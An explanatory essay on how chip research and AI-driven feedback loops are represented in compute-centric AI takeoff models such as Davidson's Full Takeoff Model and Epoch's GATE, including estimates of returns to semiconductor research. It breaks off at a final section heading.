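# Automated chip research in compute-centric models of AI takeoff

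## What is a compute-centric takeoff model, and where does chip research enter it?

A compute-centric takeoff model forecasts how quickly artificial intelligence will improve, based on how much computing power developers put into AI and how efficiently their software uses it. Forecasters use such models to estimate the length of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it. Computing power comes from chips, which improve through research by engineers at a handful of firms. Some of the models let AI take over that research, creating a feedback loop in which better AI designs better chips, and those chips run more and better AI. How much this loop could add to AI progress, and whether it could keep that progress accelerating by itself, depends on a few quantities from the economics of research.

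### Effective compute

Much of the vocabulary comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software that runs on it, so doubling software quality has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Davidson measures physical compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). One FLOP of training with 2025 software might be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software.

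Davidson ties the abilities of an AI system to this one number by supposing that some amount of compute, possibly an absurdly large one, would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) using only the ideas of 2020. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess for that amount is 10^36 FLOP, while the largest training run he cites had used about 3 × 10^24. On this view, later algorithmic ideas only reduce the compute required.

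There is some evidence for this way of thinking. GPT-3 used roughly 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2 and was noticeably more capable. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that, in recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced a jump in capability about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The paper also points out that more compute helps in two ways even if the software never changes. It can train a more capable model, and it can run more copies of that model at once, which is like hiring more researchers.

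Davidson's framework is a simplification, and he is open about what it leaves out. It does not separately model training data or the environments in which AI systems practise. Davidson also assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute (he gives about a 6% probability to a substantial jump around the human range) and that progress needs no wholly new paradigm. These omissions matter a lot for chip research because the framework multiplies chip quality directly into effective compute, so every improvement in chips automatically counts as an improvement in AI. If data were the constraint, a tenfold better chip would improve AI much less than the framework predicts.

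For the largest training run at any given time, Davidson splits the total into three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Chip research enters through the middle factor, hardware quality (H). An earlier Open Philanthropy framework, Bio Anchors, extended the historical trend and had FLOP per dollar double every 2.5 years. AI could not change that trend, so the model could have no feedback loop. Davidson instead made hardware progress depend on how much research goes into it, and let AI do some of that research.

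Davidson's slide deck, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, uses figures from the research group Epoch to break down the growth of effective compute in the largest training runs. Over the decade before the deck, effective compute grew about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. Higher spending contributed about 0.5 of that order of magnitude, better algorithms 0.4, and cheaper compute 0.1. For takeoff, Davidson tentatively estimates 0.3 from spending, 0.8 from algorithms and 0.2 from cheaper compute. Chips are the smallest contributor in both cases, but the comparison covers only a few years, so it doesn't show that chip research matters little. The spending figure falls because budgets and the world's stock of chips limit how long spending can keep growing quickly, while the contribution from cheaper compute doubles as AI starts to help.

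### Takeoff, from 20% to 100%

Davidson measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100% of them.

"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their engineering and workflows, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. To "automate" a task, AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone now doing it. A "cognitive task" is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but the physical work with the wrench does not.

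The 20% threshold is arbitrary, as Davidson says. A single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the world might already look completely different. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI at the 20% threshold could add roughly $10 trillion a year. Other writers define takeoff differently. In the book *Superintelligence*, it runs from human-level AI to something far beyond it, and so begins about where Davidson's takeoff ends.

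The length of takeoff is then roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI at the second milestone than at the first. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, with anything from 10 to 100 million plausible, so the length of takeoff is very uncertain even before considering chips. Chip research affects the speed, which is how fast effective compute grows.

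The definition describes what AI could do, but a feedback loop depends on the work AI actually does. For example, an AI assistant for chip design doesn't improve any chips until a firm uses it. Davidson doesn't expect the gap between capability and use to be large in AI research or chip production, because neither deals directly with customers, so both attract less regulation and public backlash than, say, medicine.

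### Three loops

AI can improve AI through software or hardware, and hardware improves in two ways. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish three feedback loops.

- In the **software loop**, AI develops better training algorithms, synthetic data and other techniques, which produce better AI researchers on the same chips.
- In the **chip technology loop**, AI does the cognitive work of semiconductor research. Better chips follow, and they run more and better AI.
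- In the **chip production loop**, AI and robots build more chips, which means automating everything from mining the raw materials to constructing and operating the factories.

Chip research here means the thinking done at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. It includes designing better chips for an existing manufacturing process and inventing new processes or tools, but not building factories. Work that makes chips faster, cheaper to build or more energy-efficient all counts, because each improvement increases the computation a dollar buys.

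Davidson and colleagues describe the split between technology and production as one between the quality of chips and their quantity, though they concede in a footnote that a better process can also let the same factories make more chips. The split between thinking and building is more accurate, but it is still imperfect because semiconductor researchers have to test their ideas on physical equipment.

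Davidson and colleagues expect the software feedback loop to come first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies own both the data and the workflow. Chip research is also mostly desk work, but much of the know-how is held by specialists who work outside those companies and pass it from master to apprentice. The loops also differ in delay, from months for a new AI model to years for a new factory. Davidson and colleagues think researchers have analysed the scenarios in which hardware plays a part too little.

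A mild version of the chip technology loop has existed for a long time. Better computer chips power better chip design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) observes, yet chip progress has not run away. The existence of a loop is therefore weak evidence that progress will run away, which depends on how strong the loop is.

### The law of motion

To measure strength, modellers borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe how research turns into technology. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that several recent models of self-improving AI start from it. For chips it reads:

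dH/dt = δ · L^λ · H^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how fast hardware quality is improving at a given moment. On the right:

- L is the amount of research labour at work at that moment. It can be human, artificial or a mixture.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of a researcher. It sets the general pace.
- λ (lambda) is the parallelisation exponent, which is at most 1. When researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another, doubling their number less than doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers go only twice as fast. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
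- H is hardware quality itself, since today's chips are the starting point for tomorrow's.
- β (beta) measures diminishing returns, the "fishing-out" effect: the good ideas go first and later ones are harder to find. With β at 0, a constant team would improve chips by the same percentage every year. With β at 1 it would add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of an ever larger total.

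The two exponents combine into a single number. Divide both sides by H, and the percentage growth rate of hardware quality comes out as δ · L^λ · H^(−β). Now suppose that the research workforce grows at a steady rate. For hardware to grow steadily as well, the boost from L^λ has to offset exactly the drag from H^(−β), which means that λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of H. Rearranged:

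growth rate of H = (λ / β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. When a workforce grows exponentially, cumulative research input grows at the same rate as the workforce, so r is also the number of times hardware quality doubles whenever cumulative research input doubles. Modellers count cumulative input because technology builds on earlier work. Two hundred people working for a year contribute twice as much input as a hundred, but nobody expects chip quality to double as soon as a firm doubles its staff.

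The definition of r applies equally to human and AI research, so researchers can estimate r from the historical record. For chips, Davidson's fit gives about 5, before several adjustments, some upward and some downward.

### What happens when the output comes back as input

In Jones's world the workforce grows because the population does. Once AI does the research, the workforce grows because chips improve. With a fixed budget for computing, chips that deliver twice the FLOP per dollar run twice as many AI researchers. (More compute also trains better researchers, so the true link is probably stronger than one-for-one.)

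Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) illustrate the consequence with an example in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* Suppose 200 units of cumulative input have produced an output of 20 units, and the system reinvests a tenth of its output. Reinvestment is 2 units, so input grows by 1%. If output has doubled to 40 by the time input reaches 400 units, reinvestment is 4 units and input still grows by 1%. If output has instead doubled twice, to 80, reinvestment is 8 units and input grows by 2%. If output has risen only to 28, input growth drops to 0.7%.

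The figures below carry their example forward for three values of r, with continuous reinvestment and no duplication of work (λ = 1).

| r | Growth of input at 200, 400 and 800 units | Periods for input to double, three times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1%, 0.7%, 0.5% | 83, 117, 166 |
| 1 | 1%, 1%, 1% | 69, 69, 69 |
| 2 | 1%, 2%, 4% | 50, 25, 12.5 |

When r is 2, each doubling of input takes half as long as the last. The total time stays under 100 periods however many doublings there are, so input in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth. When r is 0.5, the feedback loop still operates and input still grows without limit, but each doubling takes about 40% longer than the last.

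If L is proportional to H, the law of motion makes the growth rate of hardware proportional to H^(λ−β). This rate rises over time when λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1, and falls when r is below 1. This is the simplest form of the acceleration condition. Each doubling of H takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2, and a first doubling of chip quality that takes 24 months is followed by doublings that take 17, 12 and 8.5 months. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but the doublings take 24, 20, 17 and 14 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on λ and β separately, and two models with the same r can predict explosions years apart.

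Ord makes the same substitution for software efficiency and gets an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which he calls r. His r differs from λ/β, although both cross 1 at the same point, so readers who move between the two literatures should check which one is meant.

The chip version of this reasoning predates the economic version. Ord recounts a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the work of keeping Moore's Law going and computing speed first doubles in two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years in total. In terms of the law of motion, the model sets λ to 1 (no duplicated work) and β to 0 (no diminishing returns). Chip research has in fact needed more and more labour and capital to stay on trend, so β is well above zero, and the debate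 is about how far above.

The fixed computing budget is also a simplification, because better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy spends more on research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback loop in the same model as the technological ones.

### A speed-up, an acceleration and a high speed

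People who talk about AI "exploding" may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. The first is that progress would get a one-off speed-up if a much larger number of AI researchers replaced human chip researchers. The second is that progress would then accelerate, continuing to get faster. The third is about how fast progress would become in absolute terms. Davidson and colleagues list these as separate features of the transition, along with how suddenly it happens and where it levels off.

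A one-off speed-up does not require feedback. Suppose that automation multiplies research labour by ten and that labour then stays at that level. The growth rate of hardware jumps by a factor of 10^λ, then falls because of diminishing returns. By the law of motion, growth returns to its old rate once hardware has improved by a factor of 10^r. Davidson similarly notes in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy report that the boost he calculates from automating half of research tasks is short-term and fades as faster progress uses up the available ideas.

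With feedback but with r below 1, the boost still fades, though more slowly. Suppose chip quality doubled every 30 months before automation, automation multiplies research labour by ten, and labour then grows in proportion to H. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so that r = 0.5, the next four doublings take about 11, 16, 23 and 32 months. Progress slows throughout, but chips still improve sixteenfold in under seven years, compared with ten on the old trend. A loop with r = 2 (λ = 0.5, β = 0.25), no initial boost and a first doubling of 30 months accelerates from the start, but it stays behind the decelerating loop until the fifth doubling. Over the next few years, then, the size of the initial boost matters at least as much as r. This is why Davidson and colleagues are willing to speak of an intelligence explosion even without acceleration, if replacing humans with AI makes progress fast enough.

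Growth can also accelerate while remaining slow. Davidson and colleagues give the human population as an example of a feedback loop with r above 1 on average, since more people farmed more land and also thought up better ways to farm it. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. For most of that time, the acceleration was too gradual for anyone alive to notice.

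How fast progress eventually gets depends on δ, the delays in each round of the loop and the physical limits of chips, none of which are included in r. The infinity in the equations is not a reliable prediction of that speed either. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in it literally, and he shows that it depends partly on the choice of a power law. If growth followed H · log(H) instead, hardware would outgrow every exponential but never reach infinity at a finite date. He also shows that a loop with a minimum time per round can never produce a singularity, however large the gain from each round. Chip research is such a loop, because chips based on a new idea have to be manufactured before they can run anything.

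## How do simulation models of takeoff represent chip research?

In addition to the law of motion, which describes how research improves chips, a simulation needs rules for who does the research, who pays for it, and how long a better chip takes to reach a data centre. Two public models with such rules are Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch's GATE (March 2025). Epoch took its estimate of the returns to chip research from Davidson, but AI does chip research directly in Davidson's model and not in GATE.

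### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson describes the model at length in his *Takeoff speeds report*. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a playground where anyone can change the parameters and rerun the model.

Computing power in Davidson's model is the number of chips multiplied by their quality. The number of chips grows as firms build factories, at about 22% a year once the world is trying hard to increase production. (Davidson's rates compound continuously, so 22% multiplies the total by 1.25 each year.) Quality grows only through research. Davidson ignores the price rises that a rush for chips would cause. This keeps chip production and chip technology in separate equations, but it makes compute cheaper in the model than it would be in a boom.

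Integrating the law of motion gives the form Davidson uses for quality:

H = constant × (running total of L^λ)^(1/β)

The model raises each year's research to the power λ, to account for duplicated work, before adding it to the running total. The playground calls λ the parallelisation penalty and sets it to 0.7 by default, so ten times as much research in a year adds about five times as much to the total. If λ is 1, the outer exponent is r. Davidson's median r for chips is 5.2, from a fit to graphics chips, and at that value each doubling of chip quality takes about 14% more research than the one before. For software he assumes an r of 1.25, so each doubling takes 74% more research than the one before.

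The model's research input starts at about $80 billion a year, roughly what the world's semiconductor firms spent on research and development in 2022. This covers people and equipment, and AI's contribution is added on top. Davidson is unsure that semiconductor research is the right category. Chips also depend on materials science and on electronics more broadly, and computing and electronics research together might come to $400 billion. But research aimed specifically at AI chips might be only a few billion dollars, which would leave far more room for rapid growth. He thinks the narrow category matters more in the short run, when engineers adapt existing processes to AI, and the broad one matters more once progress requires new kinds of computing. The model may therefore underestimate chip progress early on and overestimate it later.

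Spending on chip research has recently grown by 4 or 5% a year. In the model, it continues at that pace until investors "wake up" to AI's value, when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Growth then rises to 17% a year. Davidson bases this figure on comparable surges. American defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research at 36% from a small base. More recently, research spending at the chip firms ASML and NVIDIA has grown at 17% and 19%. He would be surprised by anything under 8% or over 35%, and he calls the numbers in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Growth stops once chip research takes up 3% of world output, about $2.5 trillion. Spending would take about twenty years to reach that level at 17% growth, since it is some 35 times the current level, so the cap hardly matters in a short takeoff.

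If cumulative research grew at 17% a year, an r of 5.2 would make FLOP per dollar grow at 88% a year and double every nine months. But cumulative research responds slowly to faster spending growth, because decades of past work make up most of the total. The table shows how slowly, assuming that annual spending had always grown at 5% and then switches to 17%, with no help from AI.

| Years after the switch | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar |
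|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 26% | 32 months |
| 5 | 8% | 44% | 19 months |
| 10 | 12% | 61% | 14 months |
| 20 | 16% | 82% | 10 months |

With Davidson's best guesses for every parameter, AI can automate 20% of tasks in about 2036 and all of them in 2040. Extra human spending therefore barely has time to speed up chips before takeoff ends. Davidson worries that this is too conservative, since governments and firms might raise chip research in one large step instead of gradually. Tripling it overnight would raise the growth of FLOP per dollar from 26% to 78% if no work overlapped (λ = 1), or to about 56% if λ were 0.7.

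The deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* lists two ways better AI can lead to more compute. AI can raise economic output, which attracts investment, or it can do hardware research itself.

For the second route, the model gives every task a threshold of effective training compute. Under Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 5% of tasks once the largest training run reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP, 20% at 10^32, half at 10^33.7 and all of them at 10^36. Once AI automates a research task, the people who did it immediately move to the remaining tasks. If AI automates 20% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 25% more people.

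The tasks are complements, so finished circuit simulations are of limited use if nobody can interpret them. A substitution parameter, set to −0.5 for research by default, controls how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Suppose AI does half the tasks in unlimited quantity and the researchers all move to the other half. Research output can then rise at most eightfold, because the automated half stops being a constraint (a factor of four) and twice as many people work on the rest (a factor of two). With λ at 0.7, that eightfold rise speeds up chip progress by a factor of about 4.3. Changing the substitution parameter to −1.25 lowers the limit on research output from a factor of 8 to 3.5. A reader who thinks chip research has many awkward steps that AI can't do has more reason to change this parameter than r.

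In Davidson's model, firms can sell chips that use an improvement after a one-year delay. Davidson chose one year as an average over improvements that need a new factory and improvements that don't. The improvement only affects newly made chips, and it takes months or years more to make enough of them to change the world's total stock. Including this second lag makes takeoff slightly slower. The model also limits progress by having r fall towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches its physical limit.

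### What chips contribute to the result

The growth rates of the three factors in effective compute add up, so Davidson's central estimates show how much of the growth comes from chips. Just after wake-up, and before AI helps, spending on the largest training run grows at 97% a year, software at 31% and FLOP per dollar at about 26%. Chips account for roughly a sixth of the total. Spending cannot keep growing at 97%, because most of that growth comes from giving a single training run a bigger share of the world's chips, and Davidson thinks that share can grow by only one to three orders of magnitude. After that, spending grows no faster than chip production, at 22%. If this happened five years after wake-up, chips would supply 45% of the growth.

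Chip research is therefore a minor factor in a takeoff of three or four years and potentially the largest factor in a takeoff of ten. This is consistent with the deck's estimate of how much cheaper compute gets during takeoff, which implies that compute per dollar grows about 46% a year. That is faster than human spending alone would raise it in the first few years, and AI's own research probably accounts for the difference.

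Chips matter more after takeoff ends. In the model, the world can typically run ten billion AGIs less than two years after training the first one. Davidson attributes this partly to the large amount of compute needed to train AGI, which can also run many copies, and partly to AI improving hardware and software extremely quickly around that time. A forecast that stops at 100% automation leaves out most of this.

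### Objections to the 2023 model

Trent Kannegieter argues for later dates in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*. He accepts the feedback loop but gives five reasons it would run more slowly. Training data may get worse as AI-generated text fills the internet, and 2020 methods may never produce reliable abstract reasoning, however much compute they get. Automation may add less to GDP than Davidson assumes, which would leave less money for research. Researchers may duplicate one another's work more than he assumes, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips.

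The point about duplicated work is the most directly relevant to chips. Kannegieter thinks the parallelisation penalty should be much harsher than 0.7. Changing it to 0.1, while keeping Davidson's other best guesses, delays the model's date for full automation from 2040 to 2045. At 0.1, ten times as much research speeds up chip progress by only 26%. The same penalty applies to software research, so the five-year delay combines its effects on chips and software.

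One commenter objected that a penalty for parallel work should not apply when AI makes each existing researcher faster. If an assistant writes all the code and the same team works twice as fast, no additional people are duplicating work. The logic seems right to me, and it exposes a weakness in the model, where the exponent λ reduces all research output whatever its source. Doubling everyone's speed counts as a gain of 62% when λ is 0.7, and of 7% when it is 0.1. The commenter also found that the change added only two or three years under settings in which AGI arrives sooner. Kannegieter kept his figure but agreed that it holds for the best-guess settings.

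Davidson replied that the review made many good points, but focused on where he disagreed. Kannegieter accepted two of his counterarguments. Investment in AI can rise even if GDP does not, because the share of GDP going to it can rise, and new talent entering the field offsets some of the diminishing returns to each extra researcher. Neither counterargument establishes what the penalty should be. Kannegieter was also asked why AI research should be more wasteful than other fields, most of which also have secretive rivals and ill-informed investors. He conceded that a comparison would strengthen his case, but argued that a hype cycle attracts unusually many investors with no expertise.

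Kannegieter estimates that an invasion of Taiwan would set progress back by 20 months, until another firm caught up with TSMC. The model can't easily represent this because its chip technology can advance faster or slower but never go backwards. A user could at best lower the growth of research spending or lengthen the delay, and neither is much like losing the leading manufacturer.

The way the code spreads tasks along the scale of training compute also causes a problem. The code calculates every threshold from two numbers, the requirement for full automation and the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation. If a user raises the requirement for full automation to a thousand times Davidson's estimate and leaves the 20% requirement unchanged, the formula lowers the thresholds for the easiest tasks, and the 5% threshold falls by a factor of about twelve. Investors then wake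 up roughly two and a half years earlier, and the surge in chip research also starts earlier. There's no obvious reason why pessimism about the last tasks should bring forward investment in chips, so this effect of the formula could mislead anyone using the playground to test a view about late-stage bottlenecks.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch, puts a similar account of AI development inside a standard model of economic growth. Davidson's investors follow a rule and wake up at a set point, whereas GATE has an imaginary planner who foresees the consequences, so there is no sudden wake-up. To maximise the long-run value of consumption, the planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. An optional setting makes the planner underestimate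 the benefits of research, as private firms do when rivals can copy their ideas.

Chip quality follows the law of motion with spending in place of labour:

growth rate of H = θ · I^λ · H^(−φ)

Here I is annual spending on hardware research, and φ (phi) has the same role as β. By default, λ is 0.14, φ is 0.0769, and research spending starts at $100 billion a year. The constant θ (theta) is set at 0.192 so that H initially grows at 27.5% a year.

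Because the model measures research in dollars, it doesn't have to track human and AI researchers separately. Its authors argue that total investment becomes a better measure of research as AI takes over from people, and that a user who expects human bottlenecks can lower λ. But this shortcut removes most of the chip technology loop, leaving only the investment route from Davidson's deck. Better AI increases chip research only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on it. A dollar of research spending buys the same amount of progress whether AI researchers are expensive or nearly free, so cheaper chips do not lead directly to more chip research.

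The appendix derives its λ of 0.14 from 0.4, an estimate of how much research labour speeds up progress that comes mainly from data on Stockfish, a chess program. The authors multiply 0.4 by 0.35 because money does not turn fully into labour, as when higher budgets push up salaries. They obtain φ from Davidson's 5.2, which they read as the ratio of λ to φ, but they divide the original 0.4 by it rather than 0.14, which gives 0.0769. The model's ratio of λ to φ is therefore 0.14 divided by 0.0769, or about 1.8, well below the 5.2 they cite.

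Davidson estimated 5.2 using research measured in inflation-adjusted dollars, so his figure already includes any losses in turning money into research. GATE's defaults make sense only if past spending turned into research one for one and future spending will do so much less efficiently. One could argue this, since a sudden increase in spending would probably raise salaries more than the steady growth of the past did, but the appendix does not include that argument. If both exponents referred to dollars, φ would be about 0.027.

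GATE starts chip quality at 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar and caps it at 10^23. It multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance to the cap that remains, counted in orders of magnitude. The growth rate is therefore 80% of what it would otherwise be after a tenfold improvement, and 60% after a hundredfold improvement.

The next table compares three sets of parameters, each starting from growth of 27.5%. The fifth column shows growth immediately after a tenfold increase in research input. The last column adds a feedback that GATE omits: research input rises in proportion to chip quality, as it would if a fixed computing budget paid for AI researchers. Under this assumption, growth speeds up only while λ − φ is larger than 1/ln(H_max/H), where H_max is the ceiling on H. The right-hand side starts at 0.087.

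| Parameters | λ | φ | λ/φ | Growth after tenfold input | If input rises in step with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE's defaults | 0.14 | 0.077 | 1.8 | 38% | Slows from the start |
| Dollars for both exponents | 0.14 | 0.027 | 5.2 | 38% | Speeds up until chips are about 14 times better |
| Labour for both exponents | 0.4 | 0.077 | 5.2 | 69% | Speeds up until chips are about 4,500 times better |

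GATE's default ratio of 1.8 is above 1, so by the simple acceleration condition the loop should speed up. With the ceiling included, it slows down immediately because λ − φ is only 0.063. The third set gives a long acceleration and is the closest to AI researchers replacing human ones, since AI researchers would add labour and not dollars. But it is not much more reliable than the others. A chess program needs no test wafers or lithography machines, so 0.4 may be too high for chips. λ = 0.14 is also close to the 0.1 that Kannegieter proposed. One number measures money and the other research, but they have nearly the same effect on how chips respond to a surge of effort.

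The ceiling of 10^23 is a rough estimate. It comes from multiplying the estimated best energy efficiency of current chip technology by the electricity a dollar might buy in future, then spreading the result over ten years. The derivation converts an efficiency of 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit calculations to 3 × 10^14 for 16-bit ones, but then uses the 4-bit figure. The starting value of 10^18 is based on the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's H100 chip. Using 16-bit figures for both would lower the ceiling to about 10^22 and remove one of the five orders of magnitude between it and the starting value. Users can set the ceiling anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25, so they can make this correction, but few people who run the defaults will know to do so.

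In GATE, better software improves every chip at once, but better hardware improves only the chips that firms buy afterward. Old chips leave the stock at about 30% a year. If chip quality doubled overnight and firms kept spending the same amount on chips each year, total computing power would be 26% higher after one year and 50% higher after 2.3 years. Doubling software efficiency would double effective compute immediately. GATE has no separate waiting period like Davidson's one-year delay.

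Expanding quickly also costs extra, because factories and specialised equipment are hard to add in a hurry. GATE's cost formula depends on how much computing power firms add relative to the existing stock, whether through more chips or better ones. Suppose firms spend enough to expand the stock by 50% at ordinary prices. With illustrative settings (an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year), they add only 36%. If chips then become twice as good, the same spending adds 59%, which is 1.6 times as much rather than double. The formula treats better chips from an existing factory as if they required a new one, so GATE probably understates what chip research contributes during a rapid expansion.

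Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch, thought it showed better than earlier models how AI automation makes money and how that money pays for more factories. This is a strength in modeling the chip production loop. Davidson's older model is more useful for the chip technology loop because AI does some of the research in it.

### Models that leave chips out

Some forecasters leave out chip research. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled how far AI could improve its own software on a fixed amount of hardware. The takeoff forecast published with the *AI 2027* scenario that year estimates how long each step towards superintelligence would take through software progress, then shortens those estimates as AI speeds up the research.

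The main argument for leaving chip research out is that new chips take time to have an effect. If an AI designs a chip twice as good as today's, firms start selling it a year later under Davidson's assumption. A year after that, with GATE's rate of replacement and constant spending, the world's computing power is only 26% higher. If spending on chips grows at Davidson's 22% a year, the gain from the better design is still only about 41%. The new chip therefore contributes nothing to a takeoff that lasts one year, and a model that leaves it out loses little accuracy. Over ten years the omission would be serious, since chips can supply nearly half of the growth in Davidson's model after only five.

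Holding compute fixed also tests whether software progress can accelerate on its own. If it does, the result does not depend on new factories or on uncertain guesses about wafer supply or the price of electricity. But such a model cannot show what happens if software progress stalls. Any acceleration would then have to come from chip research, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) brings hardware back in to examine that case.

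## How much has chip performance gained from each doubling of research effort?

Over the past half-century, chip performance has doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort. Economists calculate this figure, called r, by dividing the growth rate of chip performance by the growth rate of the research that went into it. Both growth rates depend on choices about what to count, and different choices change r by a factor of two or more.

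Growth rates here again compound continuously, so a technology that doubles every two years grows at 35% a year.

### Moore's Law

The best-known estimate for chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). The paper bases its measure of performance on Moore's Law, the regularity that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years, and assumes constant growth of 35% a year from 1971 to 2014.

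"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment worldwide. It divides each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get an "effective number of researchers", the number of skilled people the budget could have hired. That number rose 18-fold over the period, or 6.8% a year. The version published in 2020 repeats the main finding that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

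In 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times while research effort rose 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives r, the number of times transistor counts doubled per doubling of research effort, as about 5.1.

Bloom and colleagues report the inverse of r, a β of 0.2, because they assume that researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). In their appendix, they use λ = 0.75 instead. This lowers the measured decline in research productivity from 6.8% to 5.1% a year and β to about 0.15, but r is still 5.1 because λ and β fall by the same proportion. We can therefore calculate r from the two trends, but not λ or β, which also affect how sharply a loop accelerates.

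### Harder to find, but only slowly

The paper's title seems to clash with an r of 5, because high returns to chip research are surprising if ideas for better chips are getting harder to find.

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips it fell by a factor of 18, since growth stayed the same while research rose 18-fold. That is a decline of 6.8% a year, faster than the 5.3% they found for the American economy as a whole. But their estimate of β, which measures how much research productivity falls for a given improvement in technology, is 0.2 for chips, compared with 3.4 for the economy.

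Research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of the technology, which works out to 0.2 × 35%, or 7% a year, for chips and 3.4 × 1.5%, or about 5% a year, for the economy. Chip research got harder quickly because chip density doubled so often, even though each doubling made the work only slightly harder. The chip industry needs about 15% more researchers to keep up the same pace after one more doubling of density, whereas the economy would need more than ten times as many after a doubling of its productivity.

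With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, the law of motion also implies that a research workforce held at its 1971 size would have made chips about a thousand times denser by 2014, with growth slowing from 35% a year to about 9%. Chips actually became about three million times denser.

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* thinks the decline in research productivity shouldn't surprise anyone. By the commentator's slightly different figures, chips had become 32 million times as dense, and the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers as the first but added 32 million times as many transistors. Each researcher therefore adds over a million times as many transistors as in 1970. Researchers look less productive only if we expect a team of constant size to keep delivering the same percentage improvement.

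Chips also have a lower β than the other cases in the paper. The β for corn yields is between 4.5 and 7.2, depending on which research counts, and for wheat between 3.7 and 6.8. For individual firms it ranges from 0.9 to 1.8. Bloom and colleagues think chip research grew so fast because chips are useful in so many industries that better ones were worth the rising cost.

Comparing chips with the whole economy needs some care because the units differ. Economy-wide productivity is the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields, while a transistor count is a physical property of a product. If a chip's value rose only with the square root of its transistor count, r in terms of value would be 2.5 and β would be 0.4, still far below 3.4. Takeoff models need yet another unit, computation per dollar.

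### Computation per dollar

Davidson's estimate of 5.2, in the *Takeoff speeds report*, does use this unit. It comes from the prices and speeds of graphics chips (GPUs) between 2006 and 2022, and its range is 4.3 to 7.1. Its agreement with the 5.1 from Moore's Law is partly luck, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Epoch AI collected data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, nearly the same period, and found that computation per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, a growth rate of 28% a year. An r of 5.2 at that rate implies that cumulative research grew 5.3% a year. Performance and research therefore both grew more slowly than in the Moore's Law estimate, by almost the same proportion. Dividing Epoch's 28% by the 6.8% research growth of Bloom and colleagues gives an r of 4.1, and dividing the 35% growth of Moore's Law by 5.3% gives 6.5.

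More recently, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also get an r of 5 in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, with performance per dollar growing at 37% a year and the number of researchers at 7.4%. But they inferred the 7.4% from r, so getting 5 back only shows that their numbers are consistent. If both figures are year-on-year increases, the continuous rates are 31% and 7.1%, and r is 4.4.

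### Which measure of progress?

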